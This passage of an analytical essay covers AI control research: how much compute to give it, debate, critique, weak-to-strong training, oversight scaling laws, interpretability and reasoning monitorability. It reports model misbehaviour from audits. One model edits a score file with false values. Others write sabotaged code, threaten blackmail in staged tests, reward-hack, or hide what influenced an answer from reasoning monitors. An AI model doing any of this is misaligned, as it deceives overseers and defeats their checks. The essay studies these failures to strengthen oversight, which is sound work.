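Gan also makes assumptions about the returns to safety compute, including that half of learning needs no dedicated compute. Under that assumption, doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% would add 21% to learning. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the same doubling would add only 4%, and slowing capability research would be the better policy because all kinds of learning would benefit from the extra time. If all learning needed dedicated compute, the doubling would add 41%.

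The model also assumes that the rate of learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so a developer that devotes 5% of its compute to safety learns at the same rate after its total compute quadruples. This could be right if larger models need proportionately larger experiments. But some safety research uses small models or people's time, and such work needs a smaller share of the total as compute grows. A developer could keep learning from that research at the same rate while its control share fell.

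The optimistic results also depend on the danger ending after 18 months, perhaps because an advanced AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. When Gan assumes that the danger continues, a constant rule with the same 11.5% limit leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

Gan compared 13 versions of how safety research might work, varying its productivity, whether its findings carry over to stronger models, and several other features. A regulator had to choose constant shares before knowing which version was true. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the choice was within 0.15 percentage points of the best one available to a regulator who knew. Not knowing how safety research works therefore makes the outcome hard to predict but hardly changes which split to choose, because the limit on customers' losses is the main factor in how much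 compute safety can have. In the versions where safety work does advance capability, the gap was larger, up to about six points.

Jones and Gan both had to guess how much risk an extra unit of safety work removes. Neither the number of papers nor the number of staff measures this. Gan suggests estimating how quickly particular safety work lowers assessors' estimates of the hazard. That would require reliable assessors, and nobody yet has a long enough record of such estimates to check their accuracy.

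### When slower progress raises total risk

The case for increasing the control share by slowing capability research rests on the assumption that delay is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that delay is not always safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, halting development has its own risks, and faster development can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

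Their argument depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Goff (2025) explains in a summary of the 2024 version. A state risk applies in every year that a society spends at a given level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the invention is established. Gan's model contains both kinds, in equal parts at full speed.

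Suppose a society passes through a fairly safe level of technology with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, then a dangerous one with a 2% chance, and finally reaches a level with no risk. If it spends 20 years at each of the first two levels, the total chance of catastrophe is 35%. If it moves twice as fast, the total is 19%. After 20 years, the faster society has faced its full 19% chance of catastrophe, while the slower one has faced only 2%. But the faster society's total risk is lower because it spends half as long at the dangerous level.

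Faster development may also help because it brings protective technology forward and makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise with wealth at first and later fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a Kuznets curve, after the economist who proposed a similar one for inequality. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

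The argument depends on several conditions. Much of the danger has to come from time spent at a level of technology, because the risk from moving to a new level is the same however quickly people get there. The technology at the end has to be safer than the technology in the middle. For wealth to help, governments have to spend some of it on safety. The 2024 abstract by Trammell and Aschenbrenner also refers to a "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up all technologies alike, including protective ones.

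That last condition limits what the argument implies for the control share. Moving compute from capability research to control research slows the first and speeds up the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning even supports more control research, because it would bring protection sooner. Their argument is a stronger objection to a general pause in which nobody learns anything.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of when the objection applies. Cutting capability research lowers the hazard by giving safety knowledge longer to accumulate, but raises it by keeping people longer at each dangerous level. With Gan's baseline figures, the benefit from knowledge is more than five times the harm from exposure. The two are equal if safety research is about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, so that a month of it at the starting share lowers later hazard by around 1.4% instead of 8%. If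 safety research is less productive than that, slowing capability research raises the total hazard, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

Even then, safety research may deserve a larger share. In Gan's model, more safety compute still reduces the hazard when safety research is a tenth as productive as in the baseline, but that compute should be taken from customer use so that capability research does not slow down. If safety research produces almost no knowledge, however, moving compute to it from capability research makes a catastrophe more likely, because people spend longer at each dangerous level and gain hardly any protection.

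## Supervising machines more capable than their supervisors

Raising the control share helps only if control research produces methods that work. The hardest case for any such method is a machine that can do things its supervisors cannot. Control could still work in that case, because supervising a task is different from doing it and may not require the same ability. An old result in cybernetics helps to work out how much ability supervision takes.

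### The law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct states that something can be in. Ashby considered a regulator that tries to keep an outcome steady while disturbances push it off course. Suppose that, for any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Then

V_O ≥ V_D / V_R

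Here V_D is the number of disturbances, V_R is the number of different responses the regulator can make, and V_O is the number of different outcomes that remain even if the regulator always responds as well as possible. To keep the outcome the same, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

For example, a helmsman wants to keep a boat on course in a changing wind:

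| Wind | Rudder left | Rudder straight | Rudder right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the boat left | Far left | Left | On course |
| None | Left | On course | Right |
| Pushes the boat right | On course | Right | Far right |

With three rudder positions, the helmsman can stay on course in any wind. If the rudder jams and no longer turns left, he has two responses to three winds. The law then gives a minimum of 1.5 outcomes, so at least two. He can still stay on course in the first two winds, but the third will push him to the right.

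A working rudder does not help a helmsman who cannot tell which way the wind is pushing. Only the responses that a regulator can match to the right disturbance count towards V_R, so poor information lowers it just as a jammed rudder does. Wiener made a similar comparison with a patient who has sound muscles but no sense of where his body is.

The law does not require a regulator to be as intelligent as the thing it regulates. The owner of a chess program that beats every human can still switch it off. Switching it off gives the same outcome whatever has gone wrong, which the formula assumes no response can do. If one response can give the same outcome for up to K disturbances, the minimum falls to V_D / (K × V_R), and with a large enough K a single response is enough. But the owner loses the machine's work, and still has to know when to switch it off.

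A control system is "as capable as the machine" if it can tell acceptable from unacceptable results across everything the machine might do and has a suitable response to each kind of failure. Nobody can list all the ways a general agent might fail, so the law can't be used to calculate how capable an AI's supervisors must be, but it does suggest how they can manage with less capability.

One way to supervise a more capable machine is to narrow what it can do. Suppose an agent can fail in 1,000 ways, its supervisors have ten responses, and no response produces the same outcome for two different failures. The supervisors then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100. If they restrict the agent's tools until it can fail in only 20 ways, the minimum falls to two. Waymo restricts its cars in this way by keeping them on mapped streets, which makes them somewhat less general.

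Supervisors can also ask for results that are easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a logical formula that some combination of true and false values may satisfy. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations, far too many for a person to search, but if an AI system supplies one that works, the person only has to check that one.

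The opposite claim, that no combination works, has no such short proof in general. Many claims that matter for control are of this kind. It is easy to check that a program has a security flaw on line 40, but checking that it has no security flaws may take longer than writing the program did. Debate and critique are meant to get around this by having another AI system look for the flaw.

### Debate

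Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of supervision in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems receive a question and argue for opposing answers. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Developers can train the systems by rewarding the winner, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win.

The original paper supported the idea with a proof and a small experiment. In the experiment, debaters revealed parts of an image to a judge with limited information, who then classified images more accurately. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the proof showed that with optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited computing time answer any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. For example,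 a game of 40 moves with two choices at each move can go about a trillion ways. A judge could never read them all, but if each debater picks its own best moves, the judge needs to follow only one.

Real debaters do not play optimally. One known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning that must contain an error neither debater can find, so the honest debater cannot show the judge a specific mistake. Theorists have partly solved this with a protocol in which one debater breaks a problem into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with stronger worst-case guarantees. Both protocols apply only to sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors in the parts do not overturn the answer.

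Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people about long reading passages did not help judges answer questions. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. The benefit shrank when the judge could read it too. This suggests that the debaters had partly been fetching evidence for the judge, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The weaker results are probably more relevant, because the supervisor of a very capable machine may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

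*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing claims, and people without expertise chose between them before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim, which might be the false one, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after).

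Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so debate took people from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. When people answered a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but chance could easily have produced this difference. So there is little evidence that the correction extends beyond the claim under debate.

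AI judges benefited less from debate than human judges did. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not produce a significant improvement. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper models therefore cannot assume that the results for people still hold.

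Those debaters had no special training for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model, as Irving and his co-authors intended. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model grades another's answers and training reinforces whatever earns high grades. The danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

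The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote critiques of its own solutions. The judge read the critique and then voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25, so the critic could increase its reward only by persuading the judge to vote against the solution.

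Without a critic, the judge's grades grew steadily less accurate during training, and the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell even as its rewards kept rising. With a critic, the grades stayed accurate much longer and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers, though this was only two percentage points. The steadier accuracy is more useful in practice, because a developer who does not know the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

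The method worked only after the team limited critiques to 150 words. Before that, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

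Researchers now need to test debate on tasks with no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. These tests would be expensive because experts would have to establish the right answers separately to find out whether the judges had been misled, and because debate takes more training steps than ordinary AI feedback. Researchers also need a better way than a word limit to balance the debate, and they need to test models that have learned to mislead. Kenton and colleagues tested only models they had instructed to mislead, and training soon overrode the instruction to give wrong answers.

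### AI-assisted critique

Critique uses a single answer instead of two competing ones. One model proposes the answer, another lists possible flaws, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In 2022 and 2024, researchers found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics also reported problems that did not exist. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise. It is therefore not obvious whether models' ability to criticise will grow faster than their ability to produce work that is hard to criticise.

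Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic helps a weaker AI judge answers to programming and logic problems. In each of the five pairs of models they tested, the stronger model proposed answers and criticised them. Their score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in the main tests for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

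Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which the judges in the three successful pairs approved less often by 7 to 10 percentage points. If the verdicts will train a model, this is the more important error to fix, because approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Kenton and colleagues did find that a rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge, but they were training the models, so extra rounds may matter only during training.

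The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where the critic did not help, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, as the paper acknowledges. A developer could still check both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

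Human reviewers also have difficulty checking AI work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with coding agents on tasks that included 71 cases of a silent defect, one that caused no visible failure. Participants had to notice the defect, get it corrected and verify the new version. Some missed it even after uncovering evidence of it, though their checking improved in a second round. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging an AI system they knew was usually right, and found that it was hard to give them useful help.

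Trusting a system more capable than its supervisors is reasonable in any single case, which is part of the problem. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A critic that catches 80% of the wrong answers but also objects to 10% of the right ones will raise 40 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones. Because about 70% of its objections are mistaken, reviewers may start to ignore it, even though it catches most of the errors.

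The field therefore needs critics that raise fewer false objections. It also needs long trials with human reviewers, to see whether they stay attentive after weeks of reviewing mostly good work. Silva's count showed that few safety papers study people. Much of this research doesn't require frontier-scale training, so universities could do it with a modest grant and access to existing models.

### Training a strong model on weaker labels

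Debate and critique give the supervisor more help, while in weak-to-strong training, developers accept that the supervisor will make mistakes and try to get good behaviour out of the stronger model anyway. A weak model labels examples, and developers train a strong model to predict the labels. They then check whether the strong model has learned to copy its supervisor, mistakes included, or has learned the task the labels were meant to teach.

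Burns and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023, using a GPT-2-level model to supervise a GPT-4-level one. One of the colleagues was Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment project. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 80% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered two-thirds of the gap.

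One explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the labels only have to show which task people want it to do. If a weak supervisor grades 1,000 translations and gets 200 wrong at random, no simple rule fits the errors, so the strong model may learn to recognise good translations. If the supervisor instead gives high grades to long translations, the strong model will probably learn that simple rule.

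This matters because human errors are often systematic. If people consistently approve of confident mistakes, a strong model may become very good at producing them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Burns and colleagues did not find the effect on every task. The effect was larger when they added a training term that made the strong model favour its own predictions. The added term helps only when the model's predictions are better than its supervisor's, which is hard to check when the machine is more capable than people.

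Later work has improved the method without removing its main weaknesses. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained on weak labels still tend to do worse than models trained on correct ones. Confidently wrong labels do much more harm when the new examples differ from those the supervisor learned from. The paper proposes estimating which weak labels are correct and relying mainly on those. It draws on evidence that a model's internal activity can reflect the right answer even when its output is wrong.

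The theory is also unfinished. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* uses linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, to study whether a student needs more capacity than its teacher in order to surpass it. Understanding why students surpass their teachers would help researchers predict when to expect this in a frontier model. Experiments need supervisors that make realistic, systematic errors. They also need tasks that involve following people's intentions, since most existing tests measure skill, and strong models to train, which outside groups often lack.

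### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how much weaker a supervisor can be before supervision fails. They set models against one another in four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They gave every model separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill in each role. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent should win half the time, one rated 200 points lower about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower about 9%.

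They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point lead means people should prefer the higher-rated model about 91% of the time. For each game, they fitted lines to estimate how quickly skill in each role rises with general ability.

They used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only 51% of the time. Shorter steps are easier, but more of them are needed. The last column below gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps when the final model is 400 points above the first supervisor.

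| Game | What the overseer does | How skill rises with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which side is right | Rises for judges, flat for debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identifies a hidden opponent in a group | Rises for both, faster for overseers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Rises for both, faster for opponents | 10.0% |
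| Wargames | Stops a simulated AI from escaping | Rises for overseers, mostly flat for opponents | 9.4% |

The chance of success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is weak evidence that it would work across a gap this large, because a judge who tosses a coin also wins half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher rate doesn't show that it works better than they do.

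How each side's skill rises with general ability is more informative. On three of the four question sets in Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not, so better models should make supervision easier. In Backdoor Code the trend favoured the opponents, but mainly because stronger models produced more working programs, and the flaws in those programs were no harder to find.

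A favourable trend is not enough for supervision to succeed. In Wargames, overseers improved faster than opponents but succeeded least often, presumably because opponents started with a large advantage. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of supervision where the overseer has an advantage at equal ability and gains more than the opponent from further progress.

The percentages do not predict how often people will lose control of real systems. The experiments tested only single steps, and the success rates for chains come from the fitted lines. The games are simple, and the researchers told the opponents to act against the overseer. In a real chain, the steps may also depend on each other, for example if all the models share a blind spot. Automated alignment researchers, AI systems that would do control research, would need supervision across similar gaps in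 capability.

The study also shows how small risks add up over time. If each new generation of models has a 10% chance of escaping supervision for good, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven generations. At 1%, this takes 69 generations. Finding out which figure is more accurate would require the same measurements on real training and monitoring systems, with current models and with people as overseers. Additional funding would be well spent on this work because the result would help developers decide how large a jump in capability to attempt at once.

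### Looking inside the model

The methods so far judge a model by its output. Interpretability researchers try to read the calculations inside it. Two models may produce the same text for different reasons, so in terms of Ashby's law, reading these calculations gives supervisors more information for choosing the right response.

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a small set of internal patterns that each correspond to a word. Anthropic's companion article, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explains how the researchers found them. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes Claude more likely to write that word later. They then looked for those patterns while Claude worked, which gave them a list of the words active inside the model at a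 given moment, even if none appeared in its answer.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, and Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the patterns are part of the calculation. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on problems that took several steps fell almost to zero.

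The method has already helped in safety audits. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score. It edited the score file instead, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false values. In another test, researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, even when the output looked normal.

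In a third case, such evidence cast doubt on a good test result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in a staged scenario that had led earlier models to do so, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

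The pattern for "fake" also appeared in the model trained to sabotage code, where it presumably reflected the model's own deception. Somebody therefore has to interpret the words in context, and automatically flagging suspicious words would probably raise many false alarms. The method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. The patterns also make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic found that the processing outside them is mainly routine, but nobody has shown that all harmful behaviour would involve them.

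Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. Researchers next need to extend the method to concepts that take several words to express and find out what determines which patterns become active. They also need to measure how often the method misses misbehaviour that nobody planted and how often it raises false alarms. Interpretability is already the largest topic among safety papers at the main conferences. Extra money would probably help most if it came with access to the internals of frontier models, which few outsiders can study.

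### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Supervisors can read it or have another model read it. This takes much less expertise than interpretability and often reveals what the final answer does not. But the written reasoning may not match the calculation that produces the answer. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following year.

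OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed a task, and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model saw Astra's written reasoning, its actions and final answer, or all of these. OpenAI compared the second model's answers with the correct ones.

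The score is roughly the proportion of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the proportion of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score about 0.72. One that flags everything would score zero, because it never clears an innocent case.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and often left out the evidence the monitors needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few tasks. In one of these, which used health questions, outside information had influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently.

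Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than before, partly because the answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, though OpenAI attributes some of the improvement to flaws in the tests. Monitors with access to everything still did worse on Astra overall, despite the better final answers.

OpenAI also tested whether models could change the form of their reasoning on request, for instance by writing it all in lowercase letters. Low scores are better for safety, because a model that cannot control its reasoning is less likely to be able to disguise it. For reasoning of about 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. This is evidence that Astra can control its reasoning, but not that it intends to use that ability. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor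 to break safety and security restrictions.

The trend may continue because shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts. These networks pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing anything. The experts mainly worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

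To set a standard, developers would need to know how much each change to a model's design or training reduces their ability to monitor it, and what avoiding that loss would require. They could measure this by training otherwise similar models in different ways and running the same monitoring tests on each. OpenAI says the Astra results also make it more important to develop audits that do not rely on written reasoning. Its system card mentions monitoring a model's internal activity and training models to confess misbehaviour as possible additions. OpenAI also promises not to accept a further decline in its ability to monitor models beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training.

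## How far capability gains help control research

OpenAI had to build Astra to find out how hard the model's reasoning is to monitor. Examples like this support the view that capability research and control research are not really rivals. Control researchers need strong models to study, and strong models can do much of the research themselves. If this view is right, part of what developers spend on capability also funds control research, and a low share of spending on control matters less than it seems.

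### Access to frontier models

Anthropic has long said that it builds AI despite worrying about it because safety research needs access to advanced models. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it argued that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods do not work on small models. Debate, for example, requires a model that can follow an argument well enough to find its flaws. The company concluded that it had to work at or near the frontier, but admitted that this could bring dangerous systems sooner.

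Some later evidence supports the claim about dangers. A model much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 could hardly have recognised a staged blackmail scenario as a test. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that its pre-release audits had not indicated such severe misalignment. Researchers could study that misalignment only after someone had trained a model with it.

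Critics object that building a frontier model speeds up the race. In the 2013 race model, the race was more dangerous when more teams took part. Any other developer that considers itself careful could also use Anthropic's argument.

Researchers can sometimes get access to models without building them. They can rent a finished model, study one with public weights, or work inside a company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. But the company decides what renters and visitors may see, and few outsiders can examine a frontier model's internals or a partly trained version. The access argument is therefore fairly strong for research that needs either of these and weak for other research.

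Where the argument is sound, it gives a developer a reason to train a frontier model, but it does not justify any particular share of resources for control research. Once the model exists, the developer can still use more of its compute to study the model and wait longer before training the next one.

### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether the models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers just as much. The company had a team of Claude agents work on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the performance gap between the models in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. People had chosen the problem and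 how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. A few of the ten, such as social bias and privacy violations, belong more to safety research than to control research.

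For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work and the results so far, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program ran the model on three to five public tests and measured how much of the gap between its original score and a perfect score the training had closed. Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any test score didn't improve. They also rejected methods that made the model measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

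The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Testing with several benchmarks mattered because methods tuned to a single one did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance and the human researchers closed 20%.

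Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, mainly because the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which will be high by luck. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the distance, and random error typically shifted a score by five percentage points, the best would appear to close about 63%. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

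They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The costs make this attractive. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding the training chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

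Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty that did not, so the agents did not need a person to suggest where to start. But the agents in both groups had read the same human literature, and they mostly refined its ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known approach. The study therefore shows that agents are good at developing existing ideas, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would find the kind of new idea that control research may need.

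In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's score on simulated conversations to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is the most relevant result for the future of control research, because developers will want to use current models to align future ones. However, the experiment covered only the ten failures, and the researchers reported the same kind of score that Sonnet 5 had worked to raise.

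Most of the study used open models and a Claude model that anyone could pay to use, so a university could have done that part. The experiment with the early version of Opus 4.8 required access to a model that only Anthropic had.

### Problems with and without a quick score

The agents could try so many methods because a program checked within an hour or so whether each one had worked. Many problems in control research have no such check.

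| Control problem | Can researchers score a solution quickly? |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy, jailbreaks, hidden instructions | Yes, with public tests |
| Weak-to-strong training | Yes, on tasks with known answers |
| Misbehaviour that appears only after days of agent work | No, each trial takes days |
| Rare failures | Only with a very large number of trials |
| Failures that nobody has seen yet | No, because no test exists |
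| Supervising work that people cannot judge | No, because the judges may be wrong |

If each of 150 trials on one of the slower problems took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days instead of two. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

They suggest turning some of these problems into tasks that can be scored. For example, a system could build a realistic test from a few records of a newly discovered failure. Another could learn from past generations of models to predict the next generation's failures. If this works, building good tests may become the most valuable thing a human control researcher can do, because each new test lets agents work on a problem they could not attempt before. This approach will help least where people cannot tell good work from bad, because they could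 not tell whether the test was right either.

### How much AI speeds up capability research

Agents are also helping to build more capable models. Anthropic's September 2026 measurements include an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

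By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under closer direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI rate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

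The index measures who does the work, so it cannot show how much faster the work goes. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, the tasks Claude leads now take no time, and everything else takes as long as before. The work as a whole would then go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from help with the remaining tasks.

METR tried to measure the speed-up by reviewing internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

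The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, that guess implies that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

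The twofold estimate may be too high. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes hard to dismiss once the scores of unreleased models are included. People who see only public models could still take the recent gains for a single jump.

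Staff impressions are of little help in measuring how much AI speeds up work. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a similar survey. Output can also grow much faster than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

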